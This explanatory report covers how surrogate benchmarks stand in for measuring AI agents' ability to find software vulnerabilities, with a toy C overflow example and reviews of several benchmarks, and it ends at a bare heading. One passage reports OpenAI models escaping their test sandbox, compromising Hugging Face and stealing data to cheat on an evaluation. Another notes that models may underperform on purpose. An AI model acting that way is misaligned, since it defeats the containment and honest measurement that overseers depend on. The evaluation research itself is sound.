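# Surrogate benchmarks for autonomous vulnerability discovery

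## What is being measured, and why evaluators use substitutes

Autonomous vulnerability discovery means an AI agent finding previously unknown, real security flaws in software without human guidance. This ability can help maintainers repair their software and attackers break into it, and some AI companies have tied decisions about training and releasing a model to how well the model can do it. Evaluators can measure the ability directly by giving a model real software and seeing what it finds, but this is slow, expensive and hard to score. Much of the evidence therefore comes from surrogate benchmarks, which are easier or safer tests whose scores evaluators use to infer the ability.

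### Flaws, crashes and exploits

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that someone could use to make the program do things its owner never permitted. Many bugs can't be used this way. A zero-day is a vulnerability still unknown to the people who could fix it. Once it has been disclosed and fixed, it becomes an N-day, which still endangers every machine running the program without the fix.

One example is a flaw in FFmpeg, a free software library that nearly every major service handling video relies on. Its decoder keeps a table of which piece of the picture each small block belongs to, and one number in that table means "nothing here yet". After a rewrite in 2010, a real piece of the picture could be given that same number. Ordinary videos have too few pieces for this to happen, but a file can be crafted with enough. The decoder then treats empty space as picture, writes to memory it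 should not touch, and crashes. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found the flaw on its own. Human reviewers had missed it for 16 years, as had fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs and watch for crashes.

The odd file is a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw is real by triggering it, in this case causing a crash. An exploit uses the flaw to cause unauthorized behaviour, such as running the attacker's own commands. Finding this flaw was impressive, but the flaw was of almost no use to an attacker. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, so Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily build an exploit for it.

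### Discovery, exploit development and operation

Finding the FFmpeg flaw is discovery, and turning it into control of a computer would be exploit development. The operational component is the rest of what an attacker would have to do, which is to choose a victim worth attacking, get the file opened, move from that machine to others, avoid detection and achieve the attack's goal.

Official definitions of "cyber capability" tend to combine the three. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, defines two cybersecurity levels. A model is "High" if it automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or can devise and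 carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal. A model that found hundreds of flaws but could exploit none would meet neither definition.

A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sent Mozilla 112 bug reports about Firefox, all valid. Yet when Anthropic asked it to turn vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic reran the experiment. The gap has persisted in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model got better at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind the company's Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

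Performance on the operational component can also diverge from performance on the other two. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, runs both short security tasks and cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must attack in many steps. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level short tasks on average but completed a 32-step corporate intrusion in only 2 of 10 attempts. It did not complete a second range, which simulates an industrial control system. Because short tasks and ranges differ in both length and kind, this comparison does not isolate operational skill, but it does show that a high score on short tasks does not guarantee success on a range.

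Discovery and exploitation are not fully separate skills, because a model that can build an exploit can check whether its own finding is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, credits Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to this ability. Epoch AI found the size of the advance in discovery itself unclear, since earlier models were already very good at it.

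"Autonomous" also needs a definition. In most agent-assisted security research, a human directs the agent to promising code, suggests ideas and redirects it when it gets stuck. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the Astra model on real, hardened software in which the supervising experts could only monitor for safety and validate results. When humans help more than this, the results measure the human and the model together.

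### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* divides a security benchmark into a vulnerable system inside an isolated environment, the information the agent receives, the tools it may use, and a grader. The information matters most here, because an agent given only the source code has to discover the flaw, whereas an agent also given a description of the flaw has to reproduce something already known. CyberGym, a set of 1,507 historical flaws, can run either way, but its main mode supplies the description, so its headline score is little direct evidence of how well an agent finds flaws unaided.

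A published score measures a model and its harness together. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and it can matter more than the model. On a benchmark of 40 simulated networks that Yan describes, Claude Sonnet 4 captured a critical asset in 3 networks with one harness and in 37 with another.

A benchmark result also depends on the budget for each attempt. This is often a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write, counted in word fragments called tokens. Some benchmarks limit hours instead. ExploitGym, in which models must turn 898 known flaws into exploits, allowed two hours per task. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks in that time and 204 when it had six hours, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving within the first 30 minutes. A short limit would have hidden much of the difference between the two models.

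Then there is the number of tries. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a task that the model solves one time in ten scores 10% at pass@1 and about 81% at pass@16. Developers do not agree on k. Among the benchmarks that Epoch AI collected, most use pass@1, but one from Anthropic uses pass@8, and OpenAI reports pass@12 for its security puzzles and pass@16 for its cyber ranges. Nor can a reader convert one into another from the average alone. Take two models that each average 50% at pass@1. If one solves half the tasks every time and never solves the rest, its pass@8 is still 50%. If the other solves every task half the time, its pass@8 is above 99%.

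A large k is often realistic for discovery because only one run needs to succeed. Carlini and colleagues ran their agents about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total, and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. However, a large k is realistic only when the successful run can be picked out from the rest with little effort.

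A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the achievable maximum that it no longer separates models. That maximum may be well below 100%. ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the required exploit in the default setting, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a full score. OpenAI had based its High assessments on two tests, an internal set of puzzles and the public CVE-Bench, and retired both because models had saturated them.

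### Why evaluators do not simply test the real thing

Nobody has a list of the undiscovered flaws in a program. If a model examines some code and reports nothing, an evaluator cannot tell whether it missed something or there was nothing to find. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives. Epoch AI reads this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found. That is plausible, but curl may also contain flaws that Mythos Preview and the earlier tools all missed, and the number of findings cannot show whether it does. Evaluators can instead check a model's results against historical flaws, which are already known, but the model may have read about them in training.

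Counting discoveries in the field runs into a different difficulty. Across 21 notable organizations, serious vulnerabilities on the public record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, after Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also put up to $100 million of usage credits into that programme. Epoch AI points out that the spike could come from the spending, with older models able to find many of the same flaws on the same money. (As of June 2026 it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code that could have settled the matter.)

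Checking findings is also slow. A tool called a sanitizer can automatically confirm memory errors like the one in FFmpeg by forcing a crash whenever the program accesses memory it should not. Logic flaws, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, don't cause such a crash, so someone has to judge whether the behaviour is a fault. Anthropic has professional reviewers validate its most severe findings before it reports them. By April 2026, it had found thousands of potential vulnerabilities but had human reviews of only 198 reports to publish, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities.

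Even surrogate benchmarks take substantial money and labour. Each of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench took 5 to 24 person-hours to build, and the original CyberGym evaluation cost more than $40,000 in model usage. Direct tests take more of both per answer. Astra's test of one browser gave strong evidence about that browser alone, and used up to 64 subagents in parallel, with experts supervising. Astra needed 29 hours to compromise a build that experts then found to lack some production protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

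A model that can exploit software may also escape its test environment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 exploited an unknown vulnerability, escaped their isolated environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face, taking information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The evaluation was ExploitGym, itself a surrogate for discovery. OpenAI learned of the intrusion only a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training its latest models, and monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Exploit benchmarks therefore need nearly as much containment as tests of real discovery, and the containment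 argument favours only surrogates that involve no attacking, such as tests of code understanding or reasoning.

Finally, developers have to make decisions about a model before thorough testing is finished. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots of a model during training, and few evaluators could give each one a multi-day trial under expert supervision. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, and it paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after further benchmarks and expert-led tests, it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did have Critical capability. The company had to act on preliminary results for the more than three weeks in between.

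### Four uses, four standards of evidence

Whether a surrogate is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with the score.

Early warning is the least demanding use of a surrogate benchmark. The score has to rise no later than the target capability does, and a false alarm leads only to a round of direct testing. OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, puzzles that a model solves by recovering a hidden string, gave timely warning even though they did not closely resemble real software. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported a jump from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. It released the first model it treated as High the following February.

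A surrogate can rank models only if it puts them in the same order as the target capability would and the gaps between them exceed the noise. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%, but lost on ExploitGym, 120 exploits to 157. Epoch AI attributes much of the confusion over these two models to benchmarks near saturation and to comparisons that used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

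Forecasting with a surrogate requires its relation to the target to stay stable over time. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The benchmarks in the index mostly test exploit development, so using the line to forecast vulnerability discovery also requires assuming that the two advance together.

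Ruling out a capability is hardest, because evaluators must infer from a low score that the model lacks the ability. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument and requires proxy tasks chosen so that a model that fails them cannot carry out the dangerous strategy either. The model must still fail after training aimed at the tasks and after any changes made to it while it is in use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks, with separate test suites for discovery and exploitation. It adds that the pass mark must correspond to a real difference in what an attacker could do, and that evaluators must show they drew out the model's full ability. They can fail to draw it out if the harness is weak or the model underperforms on purpose.

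A surrogate can be useful as an alarm but dangerous as a clearance. Suppose 20 of 100 models have the target capability, and 16 of those 20 score above the alarm level on a surrogate, as do 12 of the other 80. Evaluators who use the surrogate as an alarm have to run direct tests on only 28 models instead of 100, and more than half of those tests find the capability. But if they clear the 72 models below the alarm level, they clear 4 that have the capability, or one in eighteen. A respectable correlation between surrogate and target is compatible with both results, but it does not show how low a capable model can score, which is what a clearance depends on.

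For example, an evaluator who used exploit development as the surrogate for Opus 4.6 would have seen a success rate near zero and concluded that the model's ability to discover vulnerabilities was no concern, even while it was reporting 112 genuine bugs to Firefox.

Current policy does not fully separate using tests for early warning from using them to rule out a capability. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests of proxies, each with an "indicative threshold" fixed in advance. A score above the threshold can lead to expert investigation. When scores stay below, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude from the same tests that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. The framework itself treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

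## The steps of finding a vulnerability and the skills each one needs

A surrogate benchmark can stand in for vulnerability discovery only if the two draw on the same skills. One way to see which skills those are is to follow a single search from beginning to end. Take an invented address-book program, written in the language C, that opens contact files people send one another. Somewhere in its several hundred source files are these two functions:

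```c
char *load_name(const unsigned char *rec)
{
    int len = rec[0];             /* length stated in the file   */
    if (len > 32) return NULL;    /* too long: reject the record */
    char *name = malloc(32);      /* set aside 32 bytes          */
    copy_text(name, rec + 1, len);
    return name;
}

void copy_text(char *dst, const unsigned char *src, int len)
{
    memcpy(dst, src, len);
    dst[len] = '\0';              /* mark the end of the text    */
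}
```

The first byte of each record states how long the name is. `load_name` rejects names longer than 32 bytes, sets aside 32 bytes of memory and calls `copy_text`, which copies the name and adds a zero, because C marks the end of a piece of text that way. A name of exactly 32 bytes passes the check but needs 33 bytes of room, so the zero lands just outside the memory set aside for it. The check should have rejected 32 as well. (Suppose the rest of the program is sound.)

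An agent that finds and reports this flaw has to do seven things, though rarely in a neat order.

| Step | Main skill | What failure looks like | Surrogate that could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick where to look: the code that reads contact files | Judging which code handles data from outsiders | Hours spent on the colour settings | Finding the file responsible for a reported bug in a large project |
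| Read the code and trace data: follow `len` into `copy_text` | Understanding code across functions | Seeing a length check and moving on | Predicting a program's output, or where a value comes from |
| Suspect a broken assumption: a name can pass the check and still not fit | Reasoning, plus knowledge of typical flaws | No suspicion, or a plausible story about a flaw that isn't there | Hard reasoning problems; telling vulnerable functions from safe ones |
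| Construct an input: a valid contact file with a 32-byte name | Working back from a condition to an input | The program rejects the file before `load_name` runs | Reproducing a known flaw from its description; capture-the-flag tasks |
| Confirm by running it | Building and debugging unfamiliar software | Reporting a flaw without ever triggering it | Software engineering and command-line tasks |
| Judge severity and discard duplicates | Security judgement | Ten urgent reports of one harmless crash | Matching experts' ratings of past flaws |
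| Decide where to spend further effort | Planning and keeping track over long work | Giving up after two bad guesses, or never giving up | Long tool-using tasks with a fixed budget |

People loop through these steps too. For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues watched 16 reverse engineers retrace a recent project. Reverse engineers work out what a program does, usually without its source code. The participants began with an overview, scanned the parts that looked promising, and then ran focused experiments. The results raised new questions, so they went back to scanning. A study like this can show what experts do, but not how common each habit is or how well it works.

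### From the whole program to a suspicion

Real projects are much bigger than the address book. The median codebase in *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 920 historical flaws, has 1,811 files and 613,227 lines. To narrow such a search, Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview rate every file from 1 to 5. A file rated 1 might only define constants, while one rated 5 might process raw data from the internet. Agents then started on the highest-rated files.

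AISLE, a startup that builds vulnerability scanners, argues in *System Over Model* that choosing where to look matters less when a much cheaper model can read all the code. That works only if the cheaper model recognizes the flaw when it reads it, and the evidence on this conflicts. According to Epoch AI, AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a test in which researchers gave several models the files containing two of those flaws, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. None of the models identified either flaw, and most attempts still failed when the researchers pointed to the exact function.

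Tracing data is hard because a flaw may not be visible in any one place. In the address book, `load_name` has a sensible-looking check and `copy_text` does what a text-copying function should. The mistake becomes visible only when someone follows `len` from one to the other. Shi and colleagues found that some agents reached the vulnerable region but could not trace the full path from input to crash. Other agents lacked specialized knowledge, such as how cryptography or processor emulation works.

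Engineers often suspect a flaw because they recognize a familiar pattern. An engineer who sees a call to a C function that copies text without checking its length will guess that an overflow is possible, then check whether an outsider's input can reach the call. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found had no such pattern. The code handled ranges of numbers sent by another computer, and it checked the end of each range but not the start. The missing check was harmless on its own. The crash also required one number to be below one value and above another at the same time. That seems impossible, but the comparison gave wrong answers for numbers very far apart, and the missing check let such numbers in. Finding the flaw required reasoning about how separate oddities combine, and a test of whether a model can label textbook flaws would not measure that skill.

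*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey, argues that people and models differ mainly here, because human hunches come from experience of real failures and a model's come from statistics about which words occur together. The survey acknowledges that human experts also take shortcuts and fix on the first plausible idea. The contrast seems too strong to me for agents that can run the program, since they can test a bad hunch and drop it before it reaches a report.

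### From a suspicion to a report

To trigger the address-book flaw, the agent needs a file that the program accepts as a contact file and that contains a 32-byte name. A fuzzer would probably find this flaw quickly, because once its files got past the earlier checks, one random length in 256 would be 32. Fuzzing could not find the FFmpeg flaw because triggering it required a single video frame divided into 65,536 slices. Some agents in CyberGym-E2E behaved like poor fuzzers, generating arbitrary inputs when they could not understand the code.

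Penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a running system, has a similar bottleneck. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) examined 291 failed runs by AI systems and found that 39% failed mainly at working out how to reach the weakness on that particular target, 35% at triggering it, and only 6% at discovering the target. The percentages would differ for a search through source code, but knowing about a kind of flaw is not enough there either to produce an input that triggers it.

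To confirm a suspected vulnerability, the agent has to compile software it didn't write and run the right build. In an ordinary build of the address book, the stray zero may well land in spare memory, letting the program carry on normally, so an agent that ran only this build might discard a correct suspicion. A build with a sanitizer stops at the bad write. Shi and colleagues saw the opposite failure, in which agents claimed that a repair had worked without checking it.

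The address-book flaw writes a single byte, always zero, so its severity is probably low unless something important sits next to that byte in memory. Duplicates are harder to define. Suppose another function reads company names, with the same faulty check and the same call to `copy_text`. Two files would then cause crashes in different parts of the program, but one change to `copy_text` would fix both, so a maintainer would probably count one flaw.

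Carlini and colleagues reduced duplicates by pointing each agent at a different file, and had a final agent judge whether each report was "real and interesting". Professional reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level in 98%. But Anthropic sends reviewers only its highest-severity findings, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the model dismissed something serious. Even a correct low rating can mislead, because an attacker can combine bugs. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies with access to Mythos Preview, reported that it chained low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits.

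The remaining decision is when to persist. Some agents in CyberGym-E2E quit after a few failed ideas, while others filled their working memory with long outputs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* measured how success on its security tasks changed with the token budget. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also describes a measure proposed by the testing company Irregular, cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra money mostly prolongs runs that are already pursuing a fruitless approach. An agent that could recognize such runs early would find more flaws for the same money.

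### General skills and security skills

A task's capability stack is the set of underlying skills it requires. Vulnerability discovery shares much of its stack with ordinary debugging of someone else's software, since both require getting the software to run and tracing values through it. Knowledge of typical flaws and how much they matter is specific to security.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have its security abilities, and that these emerged from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If that is right, tests of coding and reasoning should be useful surrogates. But this is a developer's account of its own training, and a company can train on a lot of code that includes security fixes without making security a goal. Comparing models trained with and without such material would be a proper test. The security abilities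 also did not all improve together, since Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws when it almost always failed to exploit them.

AISI was more careful in its evaluation of GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch, AISI said that if models are gaining offensive ability as a side effect of getting better at coding, reasoning and working alone, their scores on security tasks could soon rise further. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* drops the "if" and gives the side-effect explanation as AISI's view, whereas the conditional version leaves the cause open. Further increases did follow. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", though training aimed at security could also have produced that advance.

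Rates of progress offer a slightly better clue. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software engineering, which AISI calls related but broader, results from the research non-profit METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months. A shared cause would produce similar rates, but so would two separate causes that happened to keep pace. The comparison also does not show whether the models that lead on one kind of task lead on the other.

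Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* draws the boundary of "cyber capability" much more tightly. This taxonomy, whose version 1.1 dates from April 2025, a year before Anthropic's statement, covers only abilities unique to security. These include reconnaissance, building and using attack tools, staying hidden, and gaining access to systems. Finding new flaws in code comes under gaining access, with the name "vulnerability research". (Confusingly, Irregular uses "vulnerability discovery and identification" for recognizing flaws that are already known.)

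Irregular leaves coding out, although it grants that a high correlation between coding and security ability is "probably true". It gives three reasons:

- Nobody can draw a clear line around the correlated skills. One could argue for testing English as well.
- Some security tests already exercise coding implicitly, for instance when a model has to write a program to make sense of network logs.
- The industry already pays enough attention to testing these skills.

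It omits agentic planning on a separate ground, that planning isn't unique to security, while noting that weak planning commonly holds models back.

Irregular and Anthropic can both be right, because a skill can matter a lot to security without being unique to it. But Irregular's boundary has a drawback for someone choosing surrogates. If a model fails a security test because it lost track of a long task, it appears to have weak security ability, even though a better harness might fix the problem without any gain in security knowledge. Evaluators who also run separate planning tests might notice this in advance.

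### Why one weak step matters so much

Suppose a search has five steps. Let p₁ be the chance of completing the first, p₂ the chance of completing the second once the first is done, and so on. The chance of completing the whole search is the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

| Chance at each step | Average | Chance of completing the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 at all five | 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.8 at all five | 0.8 | 33% |
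| 0.95 at four, 0.2 at one | 0.8 | 16% |
| 0.95 at all five | 0.95 | 77% |

A model with a 0.9 chance of success at each of five steps succeeds overall more than three times as often as one with 0.95 at four steps and 0.2 at the other, though their averages are 0.9 and 0.8. Two models with the same average of 0.8 can differ by a factor of two in how often they succeed. Strength at reading code can offset weakness at constructing inputs in an average, but an agent that cannot construct the input will fail however well it understands the code.

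This makes early warning harder. If a new model becomes strong at the one weak step, its chance of success rises from 16% to 77%, but an evaluator whose surrogates cover only the four strong steps would see no change.

CyberGym-E2E shows this effect. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had to trigger a flaw, write a repair that stopped the crash, and keep the program's own tests passing. It triggered a flaw in 24.9% of tasks and stopped the crash in 88% of those cases, and 88% of those repairs passed the tests. The three rates average 67%, but their product, the share of tasks completed, is 19%. When Shi and colleagues supplied the crashing input, the model repaired 82% of the flaws, so repair skill alone would have been a very poor predictor of success on the whole task. Part of the low score came from the budget, because more than half the runs hit a $10 limit. Without that limit, the model completed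 34% of tasks.

Simply multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimates an agent's chance of success when it can retry a step. If the model with one weak step gets three independent tries at that step, its chance of passing it rises from 20% to 49%, and its chance of completing the search rises from 16% to 40%.

### Why low odds can be enough

An evaluator can also restart the whole search. By the pass@k formula, 500 independent runs with a 1% chance each produce at least one success with probability

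1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20 each on average, so 500 such runs would cost less than $10,000. By the same formula, a model that succeeds in 59% of runs needs 6 runs for a 99% chance of at least one success, and a model that succeeds in 16% needs 26. The difference in success rate hardly matters to someone who can afford the extra 20 runs.

All this depends on cheap checking. Of those 500 runs, about five would find a real flaw. Suppose another 100 end in a false report. A sanitizer can sort reports of memory errors, but if these are logic flaws that take an expert an hour each to assess, someone has to spend 105 hours to obtain five findings. (An intruder in a live network has a further problem, since failed attempts may alert the defenders.)

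The benefit of repeated runs also depends on the runs being independent, and often they aren't. Shi and colleagues found that tasks an agent failed once "overwhelmingly fail again" without guidance, because the agent repeats similar mistakes. At the extreme, a model with a 1% success rate finds the same one flaw in a hundred every time, so 500 more runs add nothing. Repetition helps when a run fails through bad luck, such as starting from the wrong idea, but not when the model doesn't know a file format. Making the runs differ helps more, either by pointing agents at different files or by telling a fresh run what went wrong before. Telling a fresh run about earlier failures raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 34% to 41% in CyberGym-E2E. Finding any flaw in a large program is also easier than finding one particular flaw, since the program may contain several.

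A benchmark can easily miss a low success rate. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 40 tasks and gets one attempt at each, it will score zero about two times in three. An evaluator would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

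## Direct measurements of vulnerability discovery

To find out whether a surrogate works, an evaluator has to compare its scores with a criterion measure, the most direct measurement of vulnerability discovery available. Ideally, an agent would search real software and the evaluator would check its reports against a complete list of the software's flaws. No such list exists, so the available measures either test agents on older, known flaws or count the flaws agents find in current software, where which flaws they missed is unknown.

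### Finding old flaws again

CyberGym-E2E gives the agent a project's source code from just before a historical flaw was fixed, plus the tools to build and run it, but no description of the flaw. After the agent triggers a crash and repairs it, Shi and colleagues run the input that exposed the historical flaw to see whether the repair also stops the crash caused by that input.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caused a crash in 67.9% of the 920 tasks and completed the repair in 65.9%, but its repair stopped the historical crash in only 22.2%. In about two-thirds of the tasks where it completed a repair, it had either found a different flaw or repaired the historical one too narrowly. Finding a different flaw is still discovery, so 22.2% understates the model's ability to find vulnerabilities. The 67.9% figure is probably too high, because an old snapshot may contain other bugs that maintainers have since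 fixed, and any crash that a sanitizer catches counts, however minor.

The budget also affects which model looks best. Opus 4.6 caused a crash in 39.7% of tasks with a $10 limit. Without a limit, it caused a crash in 66.3%, nearly matching GPT-5.4's score with the $10 limit.

All these flaws are public, so models may have memorized them in training. To test this, Shi and colleagues compared flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Opus 4.5 completed 19.4% of the older tasks and 18.8% of the newer ones, while GPT-5.2-Codex fell from 21.7% to 13.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the drop for GPT-5.2-Codex is large enough that memorization remains a concern. The agents may also have seen more than intended, because the paper's account of a typical successful run begins with the agent reading a description of the vulnerability, which this setting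 is supposed to withhold.

The tasks cover only memory errors in C and C++, and they come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source projects. They are therefore unlikely to include a flaw that fuzzers miss, like the one in FFmpeg.

*HoF-Bench* covers more kinds of flaw but leaves models much less code to search. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten small or inexpensive models to find 95 CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) that AISLE's scanner had already found in eight projects. Each task points the model to one to seven files, including the one with the flaw, and the median total length is 911 lines. A larger model gives credit only if a report identifies the same code path, cause, attack condition and impact as the CVE.

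A deliberately minimal analyser using GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) in at least one of four passes. This mostly shows how well it recognizes flaws in pre-selected code. The result also depends heavily on the programming language. The median model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws but 31% of those in C.

The choice of flaws favours AI scanners, since an AI scanner had already found each one. The paper's authors all worked for or with AISLE. They acknowledge this, and that models may have seen the public CVEs in training. They tested no frontier model as a detector, so the 68% is not an estimate of what the best models can do.

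### Flaws that earned a bounty

Many flaws never cause a crash. In Lunary, a platform for AI developers, one user could delete another user's project because the code did not check who owned it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced an automatic test for such flaws. The agent must submit an exploit that works on the vulnerable version but fails on a version with one known flaw repaired, which shows that the exploit depended on that flaw.

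BountyBench contains 40 flaws found in 25 systems. Organizations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. In the Detect task, the agent gets the code, the running servers and any user accounts it needs, but no hint about the flaw. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI running o3, succeeded on 12.5% of tasks with up to three attempts each. When it had the full bounty report, it exploited 47.5% of the flaws.

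That agent had more trouble finding the flaw than exploiting it, whereas Opus 4.6 found Firefox flaws easily but almost never exploited them. The type of software may explain the difference. Exploiting a missing ownership check in a web application can take a few ordinary requests, while exploiting a browser usually requires controlling corrupted memory. A relation between discovery and exploitation fitted on web applications may therefore not hold for browsers.

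Of the $9,700 in bounties that all the agents detected, $7,920 was for flaws disclosed after the models' training data ended, so memorization is probably not the main problem. An agent that finds an unlisted flaw gets credit only if its exploit visibly damages the server or data. The results also come from early 2025 and show little about current models. The public data on Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page cover 10 systems and 24 tasks, but only 28% of the combinations have results, which is too few to check a surrogate against.

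### Open-ended searches

Scores on past flaws usually measure a form of recall, the share of listed flaws that an agent finds. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that this recall is biased because nobody can know what share of all the flaws a list contains. They instead use a surrogate task, in which the agent must predict an input that makes a program take a specified branch.

They also let five models search 11 programs for 12 hours each, starting from inputs that a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours. People then confirmed the bugs. This is a rare case where the same models have both a surrogate score and a count of real findings:

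| Model | Specified branches reached, with feedback | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max (preview version in the bug search) | 55.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0 |

The two orders agree, apart from a tie. If the measures were unrelated, that would happen about one time in 60. But some of these models may be better at everything, in which case many other tests would produce the same order. The bugs include hangs and incorrect behaviour as well as vulnerabilities.

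dfbench is closer to a professional audit. According to depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), the security company's benchmark contains 910 disclosed flaws in 253 tasks, each built around a snapshot of real software. The median snapshot has 2,169 files, and some flaws become visible only when the agent reads several repositories together. The agent has no network access and sees no later history. To limit memorization, depthfirst keeps the tasks private, and it removed those in which a model cited a CVE number or named the flaw without opening the file responsible. A model that remembered a flaw but opened the file anyway would pass this check.

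depthfirst plots recall for 20 models, including Mythos 5 and its own dfs-large1, on a scale from 20% to 70%. It also estimates precision, the share of reports that are correct, which is harder because an unexpected report might be a real flaw that nobody has listed. Its solution is to use files in popular projects where someone fixed a flaw and nobody reported another for at least nine months. Any further report about such a file is then presumed false.

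How safe is that presumption? Let π be the share of these files that contained another flaw when the first was fixed, and Q(t) the share in which nobody reported another within t days. Files with no other flaw always stay quiet, so they make up (1 − π)/Q(t) of the quiet ones, and

P(another flaw | quiet for t days) = 1 − (1 − π) / Q(t)

depthfirst assumes π = 10% and finds that the risk falls below 2% after about 500 quiet days in the most popular projects. It points out that any value of π would give a falling curve. That is true, but the level matters too. With π = 20%, the same data would put the remaining risk at about 13%. Better support comes from depthfirst's human reviewers, who checked the unexpected reports and changed the precision figures by less than 5%.

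*Introducing CatastropheBench* (Valentine, 2026) describes a test by the security company ZeroPath in which agents receive the source code of current releases of software such as Firefox, nginx and PostgreSQL. To score, an agent must run code inside the target and return a fresh random value as proof. The same attack must then work on at least one other realistic build. The test has no planted flaws and no list of flaws to find, and a release may offer no way to score.

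This largely removes contamination from published answers, and a success would be very strong evidence of the target capability. A score of zero would be weak evidence against it, because an agent can find flaws that it cannot exploit, as Opus 4.6 did in Firefox. Valentine's announcement includes no model results, and he says a zero would apply only to the agents, releases and time budget tested.

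### What the Glasswing counts measure

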